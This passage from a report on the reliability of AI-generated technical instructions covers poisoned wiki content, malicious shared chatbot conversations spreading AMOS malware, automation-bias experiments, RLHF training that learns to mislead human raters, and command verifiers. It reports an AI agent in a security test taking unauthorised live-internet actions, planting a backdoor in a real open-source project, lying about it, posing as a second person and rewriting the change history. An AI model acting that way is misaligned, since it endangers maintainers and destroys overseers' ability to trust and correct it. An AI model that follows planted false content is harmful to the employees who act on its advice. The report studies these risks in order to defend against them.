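In the earlier example of 1,000 AI instructions a month, 20 were wrong, and the expected harm was $40,000. Suppose 8 of the wrong instructions and 150 of the 980 correct ones rest on expired pages. If the assistant withholds all 158, the expected harm falls by 40% to $24,000, assuming those 8 are as dangerous on average as the other 12. The false alarm rate is about 15%, three times that of the effect check in the earlier example. At 15 minutes for each withheld answer, employees spend about 40 hours a month finding someone who knows the current steps. Reducing expected harm by $16,000 is still worth that time, though employees who need an answer at night may follow the old page anyway.

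The company can lower the false alarm rate by reviewing pages before they expire. Reviewing 3,000 pages once a year, at 20 minutes each, takes about 83 hours a month, which is more than dealing with the withheld answers takes. It would be better to start with the pages from which the assistant most often takes commands for live systems. If there are 600 of those, reviewing them takes about 17 hours a month.

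All of this assumes that the people who maintain the wiki want it to be accurate. Someone who plants a false page can give it a recent review date and a plausible owner.

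## False instructions planted by attackers

An attacker doesn't need access to a company's systems if an employee who has access will follow false instructions. The attacker can put false information where an AI assistant will find it, or publish harmful steps that look like a chatbot's advice.

### False facts instead of hidden commands

Much of the work on protecting AI systems from hostile documents concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in a web page or file that the model will read. Filters against it look for such commands. Schlichtkrull (2025) argues in *Attacks by Content* that attackers don't need them, because false or misleading information can steer a model just as well. One of his examples is a website that sells airline tickets for £100 and promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. An agent looking for cheap flights should buy there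 if the promise is true, but the promise could be fraudulent, and it contains no command for a filter to find.

The same attack would work on the hotel-booking site in the earlier example. Someone who can edit the wiki could write that the command for clearing the whole price cache affects only one region. The assistant would then recommend that command to an engineer who wants to clear one region's prices, and she would empty the cache for all six regions. Filtering is especially hard here because a legitimate operating procedure also consists of commands.

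Schlichtkrull's proposed defence is for the AI system to check facts much as a journalist would:

1. It picks the claims worth checking, since checking them all would be slow and expensive.
2. It searches for other evidence about those claims.
3. It looks into how reliable the source is.
4. It decides whether to believe each claim, with a set rule for cases where evidence is missing or contradictory.
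5. It explains its decision to the user.

He tested part of this on 19 models with 60 invented scenarios about finance, health, law, charity, politics and useless products. In each one, a model had to decide whether to include a deceptive document in a summary for a user. The models included about 88% of the documents on average. A sentence refuting the document lowered the average to 39%, a critical description of its source lowered it to 15%, and the two together lowered it to 5%.

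These results are encouraging, but Schlichtkrull prepared the refutations and source descriptions himself, so the models didn't have to find any evidence. He reports that the best automatic systems judge only 60 to 65% of real-world claims correctly. If a system produced the right refutation 60% of the time and nothing otherwise, the models would pass along about 59% of the documents instead of 39%. All 60 documents were deceptive, so the test also couldn't measure how often the models raise false alarms.

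None of the scenarios involved computer systems. The nearest comparison may be the fake charities, which almost every model relayed every time. Schlichtkrull points out that people donate soon after a disaster, before there is much reliable evidence online about who is collecting. A company's internal procedure is similarly hard to check because nothing on the public web can confirm how the company has arranged its servers.

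### Harmful steps in shared chatbot conversations

On 5 December 2025, the security company Huntress investigated an infection with Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS), malware that steals passwords and cryptocurrency from Macs. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* (2025) traces the infection to a Google search about freeing disk space. Two conversations, one with ChatGPT and one with Grok, appeared near the top of the results. An attacker had created them and made them public on the chatbots' real websites. The user opened the ChatGPT conversation, followed its numbered steps, and ran a command that installed the malware. Huntress got the same malicious results from several differently worded searches.

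The security company Kaspersky found a similar campaign that month, described in *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025). The bait was a guide to installing Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, again in a shared ChatGPT conversation. In a separate statement, Kaspersky (2025) says the attackers bought search ads that led to the guide and cut the conversation down to the installation steps. Huntress attributes its case to manipulated search rankings, but when The Eclectic Light Company repeated the disk-space search, the ChatGPT conversation appeared as a sponsored result (*How online search and AI can install malware*, 2025). Ads therefore probably played some part in both campaigns.

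It's unclear how many people fell for these false instructions. Sophos' *Why AMOS matters* reports that the AMOS malware accounted for almost 40% of the company's Mac protection updates in 2025, but that figure covers AMOS regardless of how it reached people.

Both campaigns exploited the difference between a website's owner and the author of a page on it. The conversation was on ChatGPT's site, so a user who only checked for a fake web address would have found nothing wrong. But anyone with an account could have written the prompts and shared the result. Kaspersky thinks a careful user would notice that the guide was an anonymous visitor's conversation.

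Protections against unknown software did little because the user started the installation. macOS's Gatekeeper checks downloaded apps before they open and can warn about or block them, but Huntress says it doesn't inspect scripts or single commands entered in Terminal, the Mac's program for typing commands. IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help* (2025) adds that such attacks often get past browser protections too, because the browser doesn't do the downloading. The malware then asked for the user's password and used it to take full control of the Mac.

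A stricter rule would have to distinguish this command from the ones administrators run every day. Huntress considers them identical when they run, and recommends monitoring for what follows, such as a script that silently tests a password or a hidden program in a user's home folder. Monitoring can limit the damage, but some data may be stolen before anyone responds. A company can also withhold administrator rights from employees who don't need them. That would have kept this malware from taking full control, though it might still have stolen files the user could open.

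Huntress's evidence covers conversations that people opened and read themselves. An attacker could also put harmful steps on a web page and wait for an AI search tool to include them in a summary, where the reader would be even less likely to notice who wrote them. Schlichtkrull cites a report of chatbots passing phishing links to users, which makes this plausible but doesn't show how often summaries pass on harmful commands.

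### The agent that vouched for its own code

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to talk a software developer into accepting malware. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had told agents to break into simulated company networks. AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the model developers' filters against cyberattacks, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5, and most came from a single agent.

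According to SC Media (2026), that agent mistakenly concluded that infecting myNetwork, a real open-source program, would give it control of a computer in the exercise. Anyone can propose a change to such a program, but a maintainer decides whether to accept it, so the agent needed a maintainer to accept its change. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the proposed change combined a working bug fix with hidden malware.

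Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to contribute to, spotted the malware and posted a warning. According to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, which carries a Reuters report, the agent denied the accusation, then used a second account, supposedly that of an engineer in Germany, to support its denial. The first account thanked the second for its independent verification. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him "second-guess" whether he was wrongly accusing someone.

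According to SC Media, Demir settled the question by running the code in an isolated environment and using Anthropic's chatbot Claude to help evaluate it. Both steps tested the code itself, so the confident replies and the apparent agreement of two people didn't affect the result. The maintainer then rejected the change "for security reasons". SC Media says the maintainer confirmed that the change contained malware. AISI credits a maintainer with catching the code, but in Reuters's account Demir raised the alarm first. Reuters couldn't reach the maintainer, so it's hard to tell how much the maintainer checked independently and how much they relied on Demir's checks.

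The Hacker News reports that the agent also went through three versions of the malware, replacing each one after someone exposed it, and rewrote the change's history to remove the evidence. An approval should therefore apply only to the exact version the reviewer examined, and lapse if anyone alters it.

Trial runs catch this kind of attack less reliably than they catch honest mistakes. A mistaken command usually fails in a realistic test much as it would in the live system. The agent's malware, however, was designed not to run during the project's automatic tests, and the AMOS malware checked whether it was on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers often use for such tests. A test with no visible harm is therefore weak evidence that a suspicious program is safe.

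The test environment also needs to be well isolated. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), a suspicious outsider tested one of the agent's scripts, and the agent briefly had access to that person's test environment. If that environment had contained working passwords for other systems, the test could have caused the harm it was meant to prevent.

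AISI stresses that it saw few such events, under unusual conditions, and can't yet estimate how likely they are elsewhere. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic later replayed the run from a particular point. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. This suggests that the attack wasn't a fluke for Mythos 5 in that situation, but the figure doesn't show how often the model would get into such a situation.

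Agent controls could have stopped the attack at AISI, which is now restricting its agents' internet access and adding live monitoring. The maintainer of myNetwork had no control over those measures. A company that accepts code or advice from outsiders also can't control the sender's safeguards, so it has to check what it receives without relying on them. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

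### Who could have edited the source

An attacker who can edit the hotel site's wiki can pass most of the source check for outdated pages by setting the review date to last week, leaving the real team as the owner, and moving the expiry date to next year. The comparison with the live system is harder to pass, but the attacker can give the correct number of caches and lie about what the command does.

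To guard against planted instructions, anyone checking a source also has to find out who could have edited it. The wiki software's edit history is better evidence than dates typed into the page. It should show which account last changed the passage, whether that account belongs to the responsible team, and whether a second person approved the edit. A recent review date is little protection if all 4,000 people in the all-staff group can edit the page. If only the eight people on the cache team can edit it, an attacker needs access to one of their accounts or help from one of them.

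Two wiki pages that give the same command are stronger evidence than one only if different people control them, just as the agent's two accounts were no stronger than one. Schlichtkrull warns that attackers may also plant false evidence in the sources that a fact-checking system consults. An engineer who is unsure about a page should find its owner through the company directory rather than the contact details on the page, which an attacker may have changed.

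Reading the original passage still helps, especially when the attacker has written it to fool machines. Schlichtkrull describes fake marketplace listings that warn human buyers away but are meant to trick automated ones. People will see the problem immediately if they open such a page, but they may miss it if they read only an AI summary.

Planted instructions are probably much rarer than honest mistakes, but an attacker can choose the most damaging target. In the earlier example of 1,000 AI instructions a month, honest mistakes cost the company $40,000 a month. Suppose an attacker plants one false instruction every two years and writes it to pass every existing check. If there is a 50% chance that an employee follows it, and following it would cause $2 million of damage, the expected loss is about $42,000 a month, slightly more than the loss from all the honest mistakes.

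Requiring a second person to approve edits would make it harder to plant false instructions, and the work is manageable if the company limits the rule to the 600 pages that the assistant relies on most. If employees edit each of these pages once every three months, approving the 200 edits a month takes about 17 hours at five minutes each. The rule won't stop an attacker whose edit looks reasonable to a hurried approver, and it delays honest corrections, so outdated steps stay in use for longer. The company can shorten that time by letting any employee mark a page as wrong, which stops the assistant from using it until the page's owner has reviewed it. An attacker could misuse this to take good pages out of service, but that would usually do less harm than a false command.

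## Experiments on people who receive wrong AI advice

When a source check misses a wrong instruction, the executor may still notice and refuse to follow it. The earlier calculations assumed that employees follow half of the wrong instructions they receive, but that figure was invented. Experiments give a better idea of what people do. Many of the useful ones come from medicine, where researchers can plant an error in an AI system's advice and have experts grade the doctors' responses.

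### Doctors who received planted errors

Between June and August 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They published the results as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could use their normal reference sources and, if they wanted, open a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for each case. Half the doctors got ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

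Three doctors who didn't know which group an answer came from graded the participants' reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. The adjusted difference was larger for participants' first-choice diagnosis, at 18.3 points.

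These averages understate the effect of a single planted error, because half of the advice in the second group was still correct. If those doctors did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, they scored an average of about 28 points lower on the three flawed ones. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors harmed only those who did, their average loss was about 40 points per flawed case. Both figures are rough, because a doctor who spotted one planted error may have stopped trusting the correct advice too, and done worse on the unaltered cases.

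### Wrong advice compared with no advice

The Lahore trial compared wrong advice with correct advice and had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the doctors given planted errors did worse than they would have alone. For example, a doctor might score 70% unaided and 85% with good advice. If she recognised bad advice and ignored it, she would score 70% again. Her score would count as a 15-point loss in the trial, even though the bad advice did her no harm.

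Other studies include unaided work, and they suggest that people do worse with bad advice than with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a small experiment with ten British breast-screening readers. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's help. The AI's output contained no false statements, but the missing marks seem to have made the readers less likely to look. An assistant that lists two side effects of a command and omits a third could similarly make an administrator less likely to look for the third.

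Sánchez also notes that the Lahore trial included no untrained doctors. The harm occurred despite a 20-hour course, but untrained doctors might have done even worse. A company could reasonably keep its AI training without relying on that training.

Experience helps people resist wrong advice, but not enough. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Engineers usually ask an AI system how to do something because they haven't done it before, so they probably resemble the inexperienced radiologists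 more.

These effects do not seem to be specific to AI advice. In another experiment in the same review, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. This supports the Meta spokesperson's point that a human could have given the same bad advice.

### A coloured light beside the advice

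The Lahore group then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, preprint, June 2026). Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time both groups got planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numeric rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

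The trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences explains how the light works:

1. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation.
2. The software averages the three ratings.
3. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it is above that but short of 100%, and green only at 100%.

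If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, for example, ratings of 60%, 75% and 90% would average 75% and turn the light red.

The doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be anything from barely noticeable to about as large as the loss in the first trial. All the doctors in the treatment group saw both signals, so the result doesn't show whether the light or the general accuracy figure raised their scores.

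A warning light can also do harm by putting people off good advice. The abstract reports a single difference, with no separate result for the three correct recommendations, and the main aim in the registration concerned the flawed ones. If the 7.6 points is an average over all six cases, it could combine a 17.2-point gain on the flawed cases with a 2-point loss on the correct ones. Those effects would raise the average score when half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial. If only 2% were wrong, the same light would lower the average score by about 1.6 points, because nearly all the advice it discouraged people from following would be right. A company might accept that if a wrong instruction does much more damage than a rejected correct one, but it would need to know both the gain on flawed advice and the loss on correct advice.

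The planted errors may also have been easier for the three models to detect than ordinary ones. A researcher wrote them into the text, so GPT-5.1 had no particular tendency to rate them highly. A model may well rate its own mistakes highly, and similar models may make the same ones. Maximin Lange of King's College London also told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave confident recommendations for patients whose context they had never trained on, with the same confidence scores as for textbook cases. A company's private server setup is just as unfamiliar to a model, so the light could easily be orange or green when it should be red.

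### Advice from the company's own assistant

Doctors in a trial know that researchers are studying their decisions. An employee who asks the company's assistant a question mostly wants to finish a task, and may assume that somebody at the company has checked that the tool is reliable. Blanchard and colleagues, whose review was mentioned earlier, are interested in this situation, but few of the 18 studies they reviewed involved a real organisation's assistant. Most used simulated advice, search tools or quizzes. By the review's classification, all 18 examined whether people relied on an answer, but only six whether people checked it and two whether they were sceptical of it.

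The most important gap in the research on scepticism is that no study varied the type of content. Knowing whether employees are warier of a command that changes access rights than of a definition would help a company put its warnings where people are least careful. Blanchard and colleagues also cite earlier research on conversation, which found that people seldom judge whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to.

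A person may not check an AI's answer, or may check it and still miss an error. For example, an engineer might open the wiki page behind an answer, skim past the words "only when the site is offline", and become more confident in the answer without noticing the mistake. The review suggests that links to sources mainly get more people to check, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail help them find errors. The underlying studies didn't test this difference directly.

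Making people more cautious about AI advice isn't enough. In an experiment by Bo and colleagues, 400 people received advice from a language model on logic problems and numerical estimates. The researchers tried adding a permanent disclaimer, highlighting uncertain words, and giving advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each measure reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some versions of the test. But people generally didn't get better at telling good advice from bad, and in some versions they became more confident after a poor decision.

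People can also fail to benefit from correct advice. In a study by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. The models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than people using their ordinary resources. Any test of a company assistant should therefore include employees, since their results with the model may differ greatly from the model's results alone.

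Employ­ee satisfaction isn't a good substitute for such a test. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose cars using either an AI search tool or a conventional one. Participants preferred the AI tool even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

### How often people check

Workers surveyed about their use of AI may not remember how often they checked an answer, or may not want to admit that they didn't. In a survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues (2025), people who had more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking, and people who had more confidence in their own ability at the task reported more. Causation could run in either direction, but these associations are worrying for AI-generated instructions because the employees who most need an AI system's help with a firewall rule are usually those least confident in their own ability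 to write one.

Liu and colleagues (2026) planted plausible false information in a language model's answers and logged how 77 people used them to solve quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. Those who relied on the model too much often didn't read the task properly, copied whole paragraphs, and went back to the model repeatedly. Some hesitated over the false information and then accepted it anyway. The tasks weren't technical, but an administrator who copied a block of instructions without reading it would miss a wrong step in the same way.

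Legal filings show that people don't always check AI output in real work, even when the stakes are high, checking is easy, and they are professionally responsible for it. By mid-May 2026, a public database that Blanchard and colleagues cite listed 1,434 legal cases involving material invented by AI. A lawyer can check in a few minutes whether a cited case exists, and courts have punished lawyers who didn't. The database doesn't give a failure rate, because the number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly is unknown.

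### What carries over from doctors to engineers

Sánchez hypothesizes that AI help works when the advice is quick to check. In colonoscopy, software marks a spot on the screen and the doctor can check it in a moment. In open-ended diagnosis, the model gives a conclusion, and checking it takes nearly as much reasoning as reaching it independently. In the trials that the review covers, AI help improved detection in colonoscopy and breast screening. In one trial of open-ended diagnosis with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, even though GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. No experiment has tested the hypothesis directly, but it fits these results and is useful for thinking about commands.

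Some technical advice is easy to check. If a command to restart a database fails, the engineer sees an error message within seconds. The Lahore doctors saw no such message when a diagnosis was wrong, so medical results probably overstate the danger of this kind of advice. But many harmful instructions appear to work, like the one that granted access to all-staff in the sales folder example. An administrator who makes a change like that, much like the doctors, sees no error message.

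The error rates in these experiments are also much higher than an employee would normally encounter. Half of the recommendations were wrong for the affected doctors in the first Lahore trial, and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong in the mammogram study. An employee whose assistant is wrong once in fifty answers has fewer chances to become suspicious, so she may be less sceptical. But a wrong answer in an experiment has no consequences, and she may take more care with a live system. The direction of the medical results very likely applies to engineers, but the 14 points shouldn't be used in a company's risk calculation.

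Studies of people shopping or looking up facts are even weaker evidence, because the participants usually have no professional responsibility for the outcome. They are most useful for what engineers have in common with everyone else, such as being in a hurry and preferring a complete answer to a list of doubts.

### Why a wrong answer can look right

A model's wrong answers often look normal, which makes them more dangerous. One reason they look normal is that developers train models partly on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. This makes the model more accurate if the raters notice every mistake, but if they miss some, the training also rewards answers whose mistakes are hard to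 see.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs. People judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they could run the programs on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements.

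The table shows the increase in the share of outputs that people approved, and how often they accepted a wrong output. The reading task appears twice because the researchers used two sets of human ratings.

| Task and source of the reward | Increase in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings for that task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
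| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three. People put slightly more effort into the programs from after the training, spending longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing more tests for them.

On the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence, picked out passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, and argued more consistently for it. Before the training, a wrong answer sometimes supported one option at the start and the other at the end, which revealed the error. The trained programming model wrote more tangled programs with fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a judge wrote, while wrong programs written before the training typically failed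 the first test.

The programming result is the most relevant to commands, but its reward was a fairly good proxy for human approval rather than human approval itself. Wen and colleagues had found in a pilot that people mostly judged programs by running a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The models were also small even for 2024, and ten students judged the programs. The figures therefore can't be used as an estimate for a current assistant.

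The lesson about rewards doesn't depend on the size of the model. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models got better at the tasks and their remaining errors misled people far less often. A developer who trains an assistant to fix access problems could easily make the same mistake by testing only whether the analysts can open the folder, since the assistant can pass that test by giving access to all-staff. The reward should also depend on whether anyone else gained access.

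Steyvers and colleagues (2025), whose work Blanchard and colleagues summarise, found that users systematically misjudge what models can answer correctly. Users' judgements improved when the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence. This could make an assistant's uncertain answers sound uncertain, but it won't help with mistakes in which the model has high internal confidence.

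### Explanations that expose the mistake

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, but a step-by-step explanation can also help people reject it. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people simulated AI advice on solving mazes and reported that explanations can reduce reliance on wrong advice. Mazes suit this kind of checking because people can trace the proposed route and see where it hits a wall. In the earlier experiment with 308 people, participants also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

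People are probably more likely to catch a wrong step if it includes something they can check. An administrator can only believe or doubt a reason such as "This is the standard way to give a team access". But if the assistant states the consequence, "This gives read access to all-staff, which has 4,000 members", she can see immediately that this is too many people. A company can use the assistant's standing instructions to ask it to state what each command changes, who or what it affects, and how to undo it.

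The model may also get the consequence wrong. If it wrote that all-staff has 40 members, the explanation would hide the problem. The number should come from the live system, or the administrator should check it there. Contradictions can also reveal a mistake, but they may become rarer, since the training that Wen and colleagues studied made wrong arguments more consistent.

### Persuasion by volume

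Newer models have become very good at persuading people on purpose. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with human experts in four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated how far they agreed with a political position, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses.

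The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a scale of 0 to 100. They also outperformed professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. In a separate test with real money, an AI system got participants to donate more than three times as much of their bonus payments to a charity as the fundraisers did.

The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive mainly because they gave more information. They wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. Across groups of humans and AI systems, the average number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it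 less well.

Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. How strongly they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

A company assistant isn't usually trying to persuade anyone, and forming a view on public policy is very different from deciding to run a command. An engineer may also know enough to spot a false technical claim. But the results are a good reason not to assume that a long, detailed answer is well supported. An answer with thirty facts about the price cache will make the assistant seem more knowledgeable than an answer with three, and it gives the engineer ten times as much to check. A shorter answer with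 only the command, its effect and the source would be easier to judge.

When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, the effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring for politics but not very relevant to AI-generated instructions, because an engineer who believes wrong advice for only a few moments can still carry it out.

### Whether better models solve the problem

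Models make fewer mistakes than they used to, but waiting for better ones may not be enough, because employees may follow a larger share of the wrong instructions that remain. Suppose a weak model gives wrong instructions 10% of the time. Employees know it is unreliable and follow only 30% of the wrong ones, so 3% of all its instructions are both wrong and followed. A better model is wrong 2% of the time, but after months of good answers employees follow 90% of its wrong instructions. The share of instructions that are both wrong and followed is then 1.8%, a drop of only 40% even though the error rate fell by 80%.

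| Situation | Instructions | Wrong | Followed if wrong | Wrong and followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, careful employees | 1,000 | 10% | 30% | 30 |
| Better model, equally careful employees | 1,000 | 2% | 30% | 6 |
| Better model, trusting employees | 1,000 | 2% | 90% | 18 |
| Better model, trusting employees, twice the use | 2,000 | 2% | 90% | 36 |

With these figures, the better model is clearly safer for the same amount of use, so the argument for better models is partly right. But although its error rate is 80% lower, the number of harmful instructions falls by only 40%, because people check less. If employees also ask it twice as many questions, the company ends up with more harmful instructions than before.

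People may also ask a better model riskier questions. If the average damage rises from $10,000 to $20,000 because people now trust the assistant with live databases, the expected harm per instruction before any other checks is $360 with the better model, compared with $300 with the weak one.

It isn't known how much trust grows in practice, and 90% may be too high, but the mammogram study suggests that it isn't absurd. After only ten correct suggestions, the inexperienced readers misjudged about 80% of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. However, every group in that study saw the ten correct suggestions, so the study can't show how much of the trust came from them.

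People may also lose some of their ability to notice errors. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found growths that can become cancer in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. Seasonal differences or a change in the patients could explain some of the drop, so this is only an early warning. Engineers who no longer write their own commands could plausibly lose practice in the same way and become worse at spotting the better model's rare mistakes.

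A company can measure some of this itself by occasionally having the assistant give a wrong but harmless instruction, such as a command that only records who ran it, and counting how many employees run it. With 100 tests, a result of 90% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The company should tell employees about the tests and stop them during emergencies. The tests may make employees trust the assistant less even when it is right, so the company should also count how many correct instructions employees reject.

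## Checking commands before they are run

Software can catch some wrong commands that a hurried engineer would run. It checks each command against fixed rules, so a long or confident explanation from the assistant doesn't affect the result.

### How a command can be wrong

A shell is a program that reads a typed line, splits it into parts, and starts the program named at the beginning. Suppose the hotel-booking site's price server is running out of disk space, and an engineer asks an AI assistant how to delete log files more than 30 days old. A correct answer is:

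`find /var/log/prices -name "*.log" -mtime +30 -delete`

The program `find` searches the folder `/var/log/prices`. The options after the folder limit the search to `.log` files that last changed more than 30 days ago, and then delete those files. The assistant could get this command wrong in several ways.

| Error | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | The second quotation mark is missing | The shell waits for the rest or reports an error |
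| Nonexistent option | `-older 30` instead of `-mtime +30` | `find` reports an error and deletes nothing |
| Nonexistent package | A command to install a log-cleaning package whose name the model made up | The installation fails, unless someone has registered that name |
| Valid but destructive | `rm -rf /var/log/*` | Deletes the logs of every program on the server |
| Valid but wrong for the purpose | `-mtime -30` instead of `-mtime +30` | Deletes the recent logs and keeps the old ones |

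The first three errors usually produce an error message and change nothing, while the last two run without complaint. But an invalid command can still do harm as part of a longer instruction, because bash, the usual shell on Linux, continues after an error by default. Suppose one line is meant to back up the old logs but uses an option that doesn't exist, and the next line deletes them. The backup fails, and bash still deletes the logs.

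### Checking that a command is valid

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, describes a verifier that examines an AI agent's commands before the shell runs them. It makes three checks:

1. It passes the command to bash's own parser, which can check the syntax without running anything.
2. It looks up whether the program is installed on the machine.
3. It compares the options with a list that it has extracted from the program's help text and manual. If it couldn't extract any options, as with about 9% of programs, it lets the command through.

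For the test, Althoubi took 1,986 valid commands for 482 programs from tldr, a collection of cheat sheets written by volunteers. He then altered valid commands to make four kinds of invalid ones, with 1,986 of each: malformed commands, commands for nonexistent programs, commands with nonexistent long options (such as `--verbose` in a program that lacks it) and commands with nonexistent short options (a dash and one letter). The test used 9,930 commands in total.

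The verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. All 198 false alarms involved real options that the verifier had failed to extract from the help text. The syntax and program checks alone caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. Althoubi therefore suggests that those two checks should block a command and the option check should only give a warning.

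The detection figures are less impressive than they look. Althoubi calls the tests that confirmed the invalid commands independent of the verifier, but as described, both use bash's parser, the program look-up, and options extracted from help text. A perfect score on malformed commands therefore mostly shows that bash's parser gives consistent results. The false alarm rate is better evidence, since people wrote the valid commands for real use.

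The "half" also comes from the test's design, because half of the invalid commands had bad syntax or a nonexistent program. Real models seem to make more of their mistakes in the options. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 5,000 requests for commands on Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security work. Given 20 program names to choose from, the open models picked the right program 95.2% of the time on average, but got the whole command exactly right only 28.3% of the time. A typical mistake was `--symlink` instead of `--symlinks`. A gate that blocks only bad syntax and nonexistent programs would miss this mistake.

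Giving the model the programs' documentation helped much more, raising the average share of exactly correct commands to 73.1%. A company could do the same by having its assistant read the installed version's help text before writing a command. This is probably a better first step than adding a verifier, because it prevents mistakes without interrupting anyone.

### How many alerts are right

Even with a good verifier, most alerts can be false if invalid commands are rare. If 50 of 1,000 commands are invalid, the full check flags about 48 of them, along with 95 of the 950 valid ones, so only about one alert in three is correct. The table shows how this changes with the number of invalid commands.

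| Invalid commands per 1,000 | Caught | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 98 | 16% |
| 50 | 48 | 95 | 34% |
| 359 | 344 | 64 | 84% |

The last row uses the error rate from *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), in which 35.9% of the commands from an agent attacking a test network were invalid. That agent used an older model and specialised tools. Althoubi tried 42 real commands from a Claude model, and all were valid, but with so few commands the true error rate could be as high as about 7%.

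On KaliBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result without documentation, with 61.7% of its commands exactly right. Many of the others may have been valid commands that did something else, so the result doesn't show how often models write invalid ones. The security programs in the benchmark are also less familiar than the ones most administrators use. A company would have to measure the rate on its own commands.

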